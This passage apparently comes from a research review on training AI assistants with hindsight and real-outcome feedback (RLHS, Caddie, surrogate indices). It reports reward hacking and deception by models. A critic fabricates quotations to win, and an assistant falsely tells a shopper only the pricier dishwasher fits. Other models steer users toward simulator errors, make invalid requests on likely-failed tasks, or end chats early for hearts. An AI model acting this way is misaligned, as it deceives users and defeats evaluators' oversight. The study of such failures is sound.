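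But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the writer reply improved the judge's decisions. In mathematics, at least, an honest critic can point to a real mistake, but two models arguing about the future may have only competing accounts of what will happen. If both were trained the same way, they may also overlook the same side effect.

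Another response is to train the helper separately, so that it gains nothing when the evaluator approves of the output. This removes one incentive to mislead, but in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics that stayed fixed while the writer trained did no better than having no critic, probably because the writer kept finding new ways to win and the critics couldn't adapt. The researchers also trained a critic with the correct answers, rewarding it for convincing the judge of the truth. It improved only slowly, although a model trained just to classify the solutions learned to do so accurately, which suggests that convincing an evaluator of the truth takes a different skill from knowing it.

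A more direct safeguard for forecasts is to score them against what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If a career change has a 30% chance of success, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.57. The score doesn't depend on the evaluator's approval, so a helper gains nothing by flattering the evaluator. Developers can use such scores to choose a helper or to train one on resolved events.

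Scoring can also expose errors that AI and human forecasters share. Alexander notes that both have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Repeated misses like this suggest a systematic error rather than bad luck.

A helper that scores well on public events may still be dishonest about private ones that nobody records. It could also accurately forecast an output's benefits but leave out its risks, much like the paltering in the simulated shop. And if an evaluator rejects advice because the helper predicts that it will fail, nobody follows the advice, so the prediction can't be scored. Developers could have a few randomly chosen users follow the rejected advice anyway, but not when the helper has predicted serious harm.

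## Asking for judgments after simulated outcomes

Evaluators who are given the probability of a consequence may ignore it or misjudge how much it matters. Developers can instead have a model simulate what happens next and show evaluators the result before they choose. Liang and colleagues proposed such a method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in January 2025. It is meant to provide the benefits of hindsight feedback without waiting for real events or letting real people act on bad advice. The version published in the *Findings of ACL* in July 2026 makes the same main claims about the same three settings.

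### From reply to label

RLHS adds a decision and an outcome between the assistant's reply and the evaluator's choice:

1. The assistant talks to a simulated user who needs something, such as a television with 8K resolution.
2. The simulated user buys one of three products or nothing. A language model makes this decision by reasoning about the conversation and then picking the most probable option.
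3. The outcome simulator, also a language model, generates the result of the decision, such as whether the product has the required feature.
4. The evaluator compares two such episodes, taking into account both the conversation and the outcome, and picks the better service.
5. Developers train on these choices as usual. They can use DPO, or they can fit a reward model and then apply proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF.

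How much the evaluator learns in the third step can vary. With partial hindsight, the evaluator gets limited information, such as whether the purchased product meets the requirement. Oracle hindsight adds the rest of the relevant information, which in a shop would include the features of products the user didn't buy. Partial hindsight is closer to real life, where buyers rarely find out about the products they rejected.

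In the television example, where no set has 8K, the honest reply is worth 0 and the false assurance is worth −1. Suppose again that a set with 8K would be worth 1, and that evaluators who have read only the conversation think the false assurance is 90% likely to be true.

| When the evaluator judges | Average value of the honest reply | Average value of the false assurance | Chance of choosing the false assurance |
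| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the conversation | 0 | 0.8 | 69% |
| After an accurate simulation | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| After a simulation that wrongly reports 8K one time in five | 0 | −0.6 | 36% |

The honest reply wins most comparisons as long as the simulator reports 8K less than half the time, so it doesn't have to be perfect.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let z be the user's state of mind at the end of the conversation, including their beliefs, and let s be the actual state of the world. EU(s, z) is the expected utility when a user with state of mind z acts in world s. Liang and colleagues measure utility by adding up rewards over the N steps after the conversation, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before.

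The foresight value averages this utility over the worlds that the user considers possible:

V_foresight(z) = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs b(s | z)

The hindsight value averages it over the worlds that the simulator generates:

V_hindsight(z) = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from the simulator's distribution P_W(s)

The user's state of mind determines what the user does in both the foresight and hindsight values, but it determines how well things are expected to turn out only in the foresight value. A false claim about a television can therefore raise the foresight value by making the television seem better. It can't raise the hindsight value in this way as long as the developers leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

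### What the horizon bound proves

Evaluators can't watch consequences forever, so Liang and colleagues calculate how much they could miss by seeing only N steps. Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest possible rewards at any step. When two policies are compared over N steps, the difference in their utility is within

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

of the difference over an unlimited future. The first unseen step can change the difference by at most γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min), and the limit for each later step is γ times the limit for the one before. Adding these limits together gives the formula.

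With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, the bound is 9 at N = 0, about 1.09 at N = 20 and about 0.05 at N = 50. The largest possible difference between two policies is 10, so an evaluator who sees only the first step could be almost completely wrong.

The same limit applies to the evaluator's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. If one episode is truly better by 2, an evaluator who could see the whole future would pick it 88% of the time. With N = 20, the bound guarantees only that the evaluator picks it between 71% and 96% of the time. With N = 50, the range narrows to between 88% and 89%.

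The bound shrinks quickly here because γ = 0.9 gives little weight to late events. A disaster 50 steps away counts about 0.5% as much as one today. With γ = 0.99, the evaluator would need to see more than 750 steps before the bound fell to 0.05. If the main effects of advice come years later, the developer must either discount those effects or show the evaluator a very long future.

This result concerns true outcomes. If the simulator gets the first step wrong, showing the evaluator 50 more steps doesn't correct the mistake. Liang and colleagues nevertheless state that their result holds for outcomes from the AI's own simulator. They base this on a separate argument that the simulator's errors are independent of the assistant's reply, so the assistant has no incentive to distort them.

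### Steering users towards the simulator's mistakes

The argument correctly rules out one way of raising the score. Once the user has bought a particular television, nothing in the conversation can change what the simulator reports about it. But the conversation still influences which television the user buys, if any. If the simulator overrates an action, the assistant can score well by steering users towards it.

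Let π(a | y) be the probability that the user takes action a after reply y, u(a) the true value of the action and e(a) the simulator's error about it. The expected score of the reply is then

Σ π(a | y) · [u(a) + e(a)]

summed over the possible actions. With foresight feedback, the error would also depend on y, because the reply can change what the evaluator expects from each action. RLHS removes that dependence, but y still affects the probabilities.

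Suppose a career assistant gives three kinds of reply, each of which reliably leads the user to one action. The simulator learned from many published success stories, so it overrates starting a business. The percentages below show how often the assistant's replies lead to each action before and after training on the simulated values. A smaller β means stronger training.

| User's action | True value | Simulated value | Before training | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 |
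| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays in the job | 0 | 0 | 45% | 12% | 1% |
| Retrains | 0.3 | 0.2 | 45% | 33% | 8% |
| Starts a business | −0.5 | 0.6 | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| Average true value | | | 0.09 | −0.17 | −0.43 |

The assistant could do this without making a single false claim, simply by dwelling on the real attractions of running a business.

RLHS still limits the damage, because the assistant can exploit only the errors that the simulator already makes. An assistant trained on foresight feedback can make almost any action look good by describing it falsely. The simulator's errors also have to be systematic to be exploited. If it overrates a different product at random in each scenario, the assistant has no consistent error to learn.

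Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt works when a choice has the same result whatever the assistant said, as with buying a given television. But if a user asks for an apology letter and sends it, the result depends on the wording, so the simulator has to read the assistant's output. The output can then influence the simulator's errors.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator that takes the assistant's reply as input. A language model generates chains of events that could follow from the advice, with a rough likelihood and severity for each event. It then describes how the events might affect particular groups of people. The assistant revises its reply using this feedback, and the revised replies can serve as the preferred answers in DPO.

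In one test, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, with the names and dates removed. In it, an engineer asks for software that detects emissions tests and adjusts the engine to pass them. The original reply gave instructions. The simulator predicted investigations and public outrage, and the revised reply advised against the plan. The model had probably read about the scandal and could have relied on that knowledge even without the names, which weakens this as evidence of foresight.

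The method also improved detection of indirect harm by more than 20% on a set of 100 prompts that seem harmless but could lead to bad outcomes. GPT-4o judged the replies in the wider safety tests, and nobody checked the results of following them. Of the errors Sun and colleagues found in the simulated chains of events, 71.6% were causal inconsistencies, meaning the events didn't follow properly from one another. That figure is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show how often the simulator was wrong.

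### Rating imagined outcomes in ReQueST

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, an earlier method for robots and games that also asked people to judge imagined behaviour. ReQueST first learns how an environment works from recordings of random actions. It then generates hypothetical sequences of events, asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and fits a reward model to the labels. The agent starts acting on the learned reward only after this process ends.

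ReQueST chooses what to show the user by maximising

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where τ is a sequence of events, p(τ) is its probability under the learned model of the environment, and J(τ) measures how useful a label would be. There are four versions of J, which favour sequences

- on which several reward models disagree;
- with the highest predicted reward;
- with the lowest predicted reward;
- that differ most from those the user has already labelled.

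Sequences with the highest predicted reward help catch reward hacking. If the reward model wrongly gives crashes a high score, ReQueST will search for sequences that contain crashes and show them to the user, who can correct the mistake before an agent exploits it.

The constant λ sets the balance between realism and usefulness. If λ is zero, the user may see sequences that make no sense. If it is too high, the method shows only ordinary events and leaves out the unusual ones that would reveal the most about the user's aims.

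Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. In a navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time.

ReQueST attaches rewards to events, whereas RLHS attaches them to the assistant's replies. This difference matters when the simulator makes a mistake, such as predicting that a car will skid on a dry road. If a user labels the skid as unsafe, the label is still correct and remains useful after the developers improve the simulator. In RLHS, a wrong prediction about a television changes which reply the evaluator prefers, and the reward model learns to score that kind of reply wrongly. Developers could avoid this by asking evaluators to rate outcomes separately and then combining those ratings with better forecasts, much as the belief corrections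 discussed earlier do.

### Results with simulated users

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS in the simulated shop and in similar simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice. For each setting, they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. The large model Llama-3.1-70B served as the user and the evaluator, and in the main experiments also as the outcome simulator.

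The table shows results in the shop for Llama-2-7B, the smaller assistant. Satisfaction is the simulated user's rating, from −1 to 1.

| Training | Simulated satisfaction | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight with the assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
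| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated users bought a product that failed their requirement, yet satisfaction was almost perfect. Hindsight training raised utility to 0.18, which is only modestly better than the 0 that users would have got by buying nothing.

Simulated satisfaction fell by more than half under hindsight training. That isn't necessarily bad, since an honest assistant sometimes has to tell users that no product meets their needs. But a company that judged the two assistants by their satisfaction ratings would choose the one that did more harm.

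With immediate feedback, PPO led to lower utility than DPO. This fits the earlier point about optimisation, since PPO keeps generating new replies and reinforcing those that score well, while DPO learns from a fixed set. With partial hindsight, the two methods reached the same utility.

A weak simulator can still help. When the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes, it predicted them less accurately than the large model but led to nearly the same utility. The shop is a favourable place to test this, however, because each outcome depends on a recorded product feature, so a simulator that can see the record only has to look up the answer. Liang and colleagues also didn't test a simulator that consistently overrated one action, the case their argument leaves open.

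Partial hindsight can leave some deception unpunished. In one example, a user wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight told the user that only A had adjustable racks. The user bought A, got the required feature and saw no reason to complain, but paid $180 too much. Liang and colleagues describe the assistant as withholding information, although its statement was also false. An evaluator with oracle hindsight could have caught the deception.

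The effects of training carried over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on the shop and then tested it on general benchmarks. HaluEval checks for invented information in answers, and TrustLLM covers several kinds of trustworthiness.

| Test | Before training | After RLHF | After RLHS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval, question answering | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
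| HaluEval, summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| TrustLLM, average accuracy on hallucination tasks | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| TrustLLM, refusals to reveal private information | 62% | 58% | 71% |

RLHS beat RLHF on every test in the table and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common false beliefs. RLHS scored only 1 to 4 percentage points above the original model on HaluEval, a yes-or-no task on which all three versions scored fairly close to guessing. So training on shopping conversations can apparently make a model somewhat more honest or somewhat less honest on other tasks, but much of RLHS's advantage over RLHF on HaluEval comes from RLHF making the model worse.

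### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training by giving 200 people a shopping task with a fixed requirement. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained with immediate feedback, and half used a version trained with partial hindsight. Participants chose questions from a short list and read replies the model had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

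| | Trained with immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, although the one trained with hindsight was serving them far better. Afterwards, ratings for the assistant trained with immediate feedback fell by more than a point, while those for the other hardly changed. People who initially rated the hindsight-trained assistant higher also tended to get better outcomes, but initial ratings of the other assistant were not significantly linked to outcomes.

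This is the best direct evidence that on-the-spot ratings can miss a large difference in consequences, and that RLHS can produce an assistant that helps real people more. But it comes from only ten scenarios, with ten people using each assistant in each one. Participants were also acting out a television purchase with a requirement assigned to them, so the regret rate measures regret about a pretend purchase.

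The study also doesn't show how people judge simulated futures, because a model labelled all the training data and the participants learned the true product features. If developers showed people a simulated account of a career change, some might dismiss it as fiction, while others might give it too much weight because it was vivid. Those reactions would affect the labels even if the simulator were accurate.

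### How faithfully models simulate users

RLHS needs to simulate both the user and the outcome accurately. If the simulated user spots a false claim that would fool a real person, the evaluator never sees the harm the claim would cause. Training also penalizes or rewards the assistant for a purchase that wouldn't happen if the simulated user buys something a real person would reject.

Liang and colleagues checked their model against people in another ten scenarios, each with 30 participants. The model's shop preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%. The task was also simple, since users had one clear requirement and four possible actions.

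Simulated users look less realistic in longer conversations. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. On an index from 0 to 100 that combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings, groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 76.0.

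The simulated customers were too cooperative. About 15% of the human customers' messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's, and the models tended to provide all the necessary details at once. People were more likely to give incomplete information and to complain when something went wrong. The customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. An assistant trained only with these simulated customers would get little practice with users who leave out an important fact.

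Zhou and colleagues also found that models judge service differently from people. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and reported more willingness to use it again, but it was slightly less likely to rate the task as successful. If a model overrates both replies in a comparison equally, its preference won't change, but if it overrates one style of reply more, training will favour that style.

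More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating people, so newer models may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues also used their findings to write a more realistic prompt, which they tried in a small test with GPT-5-mini. It made some behaviours more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

It is especially important for this method that models can simulate people with false beliefs, but they have trouble doing so consistently. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested seven models by asking them to play students who had made a mistake in mathematics. A teacher then addressed the student's misconception, addressed a different one, or just said that the answer was wrong. A realistic student should correct the answer much more often in the first case. On one dataset, GPT-OSS-120B corrected the answer 96%, 94% and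 93% of the time respectively. It seemed to solve the problem again from its own knowledge whenever it was told of a mistake.

The test was demanding because the models saw the wrong answer but not a description of the misconception behind it. Still, a simulated user with the same tendency would poorly represent the people in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, many of whom kept a false belief after acting on it. The simulated user would accept the simulated outcome, recognise the bad advice and rate it lower, while a real user might still approve of it. Simulations could therefore make hindsight look more effective than it would be in practice.

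Do and colleagues made simulated students more realistic by training models on examples of students who changed their answers only when the feedback was relevant. They measured realism by subtracting the average correction rate for the two unhelpful kinds of feedback from the rate for relevant feedback. On one dataset, the training raised a small Qwen model's score by 0.555, from near zero.

### Training against a simulated user

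An unrealistic simulator does more harm in training than in testing, because the assistant can adapt to its peculiarities. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured this by training copies of the same assistant with different simulated users. One was a language model instructed to act like a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots. Judge models scored the assistants from 0 to 100 in conversations with simulators they had or hadn't trained with.

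| Simulator used for testing | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on separate conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator improved by 20 points with that simulator but by only 12 with the others. When 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks, they preferred this assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

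A larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did. Giving the role-playing model different personalities helped somewhat. Its main problem therefore seems to be unrealistic behaviour rather than a lack of general ability.

Suh and colleagues measured people's immediate preferences, not the consequences of the advice, but their study shows that an assistant can earn a much higher score with a simulated user without becoming more useful to people. The RLHS shopping study may have avoided some of this problem, because participants chose from prepared questions and couldn't write the vague or impatient messages that simulated users rarely produce.

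Developers can also check whether a simulator represents the full range of users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares how common different behaviours are among real and simulated users. It also cites evidence that tests with simulated users can hide differences between demographic groups. If most simulated users are careful buyers, for instance, training may reward advice that only careful buyers can use safely.

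Another approach uses real conversations to correct the simulator. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), a model writes a description of a user from a real conversation. Several simulators then use the description to imitate that user, and judge models compare the results with the original conversation. The model can use the differences to find what the description left out and revise it. This can make a simulated user sound and behave more like the real one, but the recorded conversation usually ends before the user has acted on the advice.

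The comparison by Suh and colleagues suggests that developers using RLHS could train an assistant with one simulator and test it with others. A large drop in score would show that the assistant had adapted to the first simulator's errors. The test would miss errors that all the simulators share, which could arise if their training data contained many more stories about successful businesses than failed ones. To find those errors, developers would need records of what happened to people who started businesses.

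## Training on real outcomes

Developers can also train directly on records of what happened. They label each example after the event, so evaluators no longer have to forecast anything. But outcomes arrive late and depend partly on luck, and the results of following the advice are missing for everyone who ignored it.

### Forecasts scored when the event resolves

The simplest case is a model whose output is itself a forecast. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and companies. For each question, the model read news published before a cut-off date and gave a probability p that the event would happen. Another model, which could read later news, established whether it did (y = 1) or didn't (y = 0). The reward was the log score:

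y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

As with the Brier score, a forecaster does best on average by giving the true probability. The model made four forecasts per question, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the four.

All the events had happened after the model's original training data ended but before the new training began, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers and nobody had to wait for them. Turtel and colleagues then tested the model on later questions, 293 from Metaculus and 500 generated in the same way as the training set. Calibration error is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better for both measures.

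| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.22 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.19 | 0.226 | 0.17 |

Training lowered the model's Brier score on Metaculus by 27%, and the trained model beat one seven times its size. But the original model was a weak baseline, with a score close to the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% to every question.

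The training signal is unusually clean because the forecast has no effect on the event, and the model that checked the outcomes was not given the forecasts. Advice, however, is meant to change what happens.

### Advice scored by how the recipient does

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a small model to advise an AI agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in many steps. Their method, Caddie, stops the agent at a random point and has the adviser write 16 different pieces of advice. The agent then continues from that same point once for each piece. The reward for advice i is the agent's average result over N continuations:

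R_i = (1/N) · Σ R(τ_i,n)

Here τ_i,n is the nth continuation, and R is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails. Training changes only the adviser, reinforcing advice that scored above the average of the 16. The main experiments used N = 1.

The table gives success rates for Qwen3-4B as the agent, with another copy of Qwen3-4B as the adviser. The tests covered 200 questions and 134 household games, with eight attempts at each.

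| Task | No adviser | Untrained adviser | Trained adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions that combine facts from supplied passages | 21.6% | 23.3% | 46.9% |
| The same kind of question, searching Wikipedia | 10.4% | 16.1% | 21.1% |
| Household tasks in a text game | 23.8% | 20.2% | 49.7% |

Nobody rated the advice at any stage, so advice that only sounded good earned no reward. The trained adviser also helped agents it had never worked with. With the supplied passages, it raised the success rate of Kimi K3, a much stronger model, from 38.6% to 51.0%. But on a web-search test, one version of the adviser lowered another agent's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%.

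This is good evidence that a model can learn to give useful advice from results alone. But the method requires returning the agent to the same point 16 times, which is impossible with a person deciding whether to change careers. The tasks also had a clear end and a program that could check whether the agent had succeeded.

### Products tuned on what users do later

Companies that run recommender systems have been training on people's later behaviour the longest. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and added watch time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back in the long run. Some platforms also survey users about items they have seen and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham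 and colleagues' workshop did this, although one reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

A Facebook experiment shows why the waiting time matters. The company removed some of the quality terms, including those that demoted clickbait, from the ranking formula for one group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

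Such reversals seem to be uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where experts from 15 platforms largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually go in the same direction. The exceptions they listed were changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. So a quick measure is often good enough for routine product changes. However, content quality is one of the exceptions, and clickbait resembles a false assurance about a television because both attract people with a promise that the product doesn't keep.

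AI companies have also begun to train on user behaviour, but mostly on what users do within minutes or hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrained its coding model on live use as often as every five hours. In one comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned chatbots for engagement over 15 versions, testing new ones for seven days each. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. User signals, such as whether someone replied within ten minutes, were so noisy that paid annotators' preferences remained the main reward.

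A kept edit is a real outcome, though an early one, and it doesn't show how the code will hold up over the years.

### Delay

If the true outcome takes years, developers need an earlier measure to stand in for it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a prediction of the late one:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the long-term outcome, S the early measures and X what was known about the person beforehand. Researchers estimate the index from old records that contain both S and Y. They then run a short experiment and compare the average index of treated and untreated people.

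Suppose a school district wants to know whether smaller classes help pupils graduate. In old records, the graduation rate is 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.2 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If a one-year experiment finds that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the predicted effect on the graduation rate is 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 percentage points.

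The prediction is valid under three conditions:

- Treatment in the experiment is random, or at least unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome once X is taken into account.
- The treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures. This is the surrogacy condition. Once S and X are known, learning who got the treatment adds nothing to the prediction of Y.
- The early measures predict the outcome equally well in the old records and in the experiment.

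Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to satisfy. For example, smaller classes may raise later earnings through social skills that test scores don't capture, and an index based on test scores would miss that benefit. The index works well in some settings. Athey and colleagues used six quarters of employment, earnings and benefit records to estimate the effect of a Californian job training programme on employment over nine years, and their estimate came close to the real effect.

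*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that conclusions from 14 days of data at Netflix agreed with those from 63 days about 95% of the time. But the 14-day index identified only 65 to 79% of the changes that were clearly beneficial after 63 days. The overall agreement is probably so high because many changes had no clear effect at either point.

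The index is much less reliable as a training target than as a way to evaluate a change. Suppose that, in the past, users who felt satisfied a week after getting career advice were usually better off a year later. An assistant trained to maximise satisfaction after a week can raise it by flattering people, which doesn't make them better off a year later, so early satisfaction no longer predicts the outcome. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave a similar example. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can break that relationship by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

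In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for an early sign that users would return to the Meta AI chatbot. They chose the heart emoji because users whose share of first-day reactions or messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. In a live test, training the model on predicted hearts raised the rate of hearts by 28%, but the test did not measure whether users returned. The training also taught the model to say goodbye more often, since people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and some of these replies came in the middle of a conversation.

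A known remedy is to keep running some long experiments and check the early measure against them. Sigerson and colleagues recommend this even for companies that can run only a few. Another option is to update the prediction as evidence comes in. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) did this for podcast recommendations at Spotify, where the goal was listeners' engagement over 60 days. Their system revises its estimate daily and tracks the remaining uncertainty, so it can learn about a new show without waiting two months or treating the first week as the final result.

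### Attribution

A user who changes jobs on an assistant's advice and is happier a year later might have been happier anyway. Developers can't observe what would have happened without the advice, but they can estimate the assistant's average effect by randomly assigning users to different versions of it. Random assignment tends to balance luck, ambition and the state of the economy across the groups, so a difference in average outcomes reflects the difference between versions.

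Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for an experiment. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment by the music service Pandora on how much advertising listeners would tolerate. Several methods that used only ordinary records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong.

Caddie has built-in randomisation, because all 16 pieces of advice start from the same situation. When the trained adviser was in use, however, the agent chose when to ask for help. Attempts with advice succeeded more often, but Polezhaev and colleagues warn that this comparison alone doesn't show the advice was the cause.

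An experiment that randomly assigns people needs roughly 4,300 users in each group to tell a 50% success rate from a 53% one, by the usual statistical standards. The result also applies to the assistant as a whole and doesn't show which of its thousands of replies made the difference.

### Missing outcomes

Developers can observe the results of advice only for users who follow it. Suppose an assistant tells 100 users to start a business. Twenty do, and 12 of them succeed. A developer who looks only at these 20 will conclude that the advice has a 60% success rate. But those 20 may have followed it because they had savings and experience, and perhaps only 30 of the 100 would have succeeded if everyone had followed it.

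The standard remedy is to compare everyone who received the advice, whether or not they followed it, with everyone who received something else. This keeps the groups comparable but dilutes the effect. If one user in five follows the advice, a 10-point benefit to those who follow it becomes a 2-point difference between the groups, which takes about 25 times as many people to detect.

Outcomes are also missing for advice that the system never gives. Spotify learns how a podcast performs only by recommending it, so the system built by Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues deliberately recommends shows whose appeal is still uncertain. Other outcomes go unreported. Users put a heart on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, and the users who do are unlikely to be typical. Cunningham and colleagues note that surveys sent to a random sample avoid part of this problem, although people can still decline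 to answer.

A model in training can exploit missing outcomes. Cursor at first discarded examples where its coding model made an invalid tool request. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. An assistant whose bad advice goes unreported has the same incentive, but the fix is harder because nobody knows which of the unreported cases were failures.

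### Luck

Sound advice can turn out badly. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had people judge decisions such as a doctor's choice to operate on a man with a heart condition. Although everyone knew the risks the doctor had known, they rated the decision as worse when they learned that the patient had died than when they learned he had recovered. Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias.

Suppose an adviser recommends an investment with an 80% chance of gaining 1 and a 20% chance of losing 1. Its average return is 0.6, compared with 0 for cash. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator who has just seen the investment lose prefers the advice to stay in cash 73% of the time, and so usually labels the better advice as worse.

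It is tempting to assume that such mistakes cancel out over many cases. For this investment they nearly do, but for lopsided gambles they don't:

| Advice, compared with doing nothing | Average value | Chance of preferring it, judged by average value | Chance of preferring it, judged after each outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% chance of +1, 20% chance of −1 | 0.6 | 65% | 64% |
| 20% chance of +10, 80% chance of −1 | 1.2 | 77% | 42% |
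| 95% chance of +1, 5% chance of −30 | −0.55 | 37% | 69% |

The dangerous case is the last row, where the advice usually brings a small gain but occasionally a disaster. An evaluator who sees one outcome at a time prefers this advice in most comparisons, and a disaster counts as only one lost comparison, however bad it is. Evaluating in hindsight therefore replaces a forecasting error with a different systematic error.

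The remedy is to score each outcome and average the scores before comparing the advice. Caddie does this, so one continuation per piece of advice was enough. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried five, which made progress steadier but led to similar final performance. Detecting rare disasters still takes many cases, because if the true rate is 5%, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none.

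### Harm

A system can learn from outcomes that some advice is dangerous only if people have followed it. If a drug combination seriously injures 1% of those who take it, a developer who wants 30 examples of the injury needs about 3,000 people to take the drugs. No reasonable review board would approve this just to collect labels.

Companies sometimes make a service worse on purpose. Microsoft once degraded Bing's search results for some users, who gradually lost confidence in it and came back less often. A bad search wastes only a minute or two, but deliberately giving people worse answers about medication could kill someone.

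Researchers can limit the harm by randomising only between options that experts consider equally reasonable, and by stopping as soon as one does clearly worse. They can also use simulated outcomes or study people who took the drugs for other reasons, although in the second case it is again difficult to tell what caused the outcome. Stopping early can skew the long-term data. Sigerson and colleagues point out that platforms quickly end experiments that are going badly, so their long-term records mostly concern changes that did well. Checking an early measure against such records may show that it is reliable for good advice without testing it on bad advice.

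### When the assistant changes the person who judges

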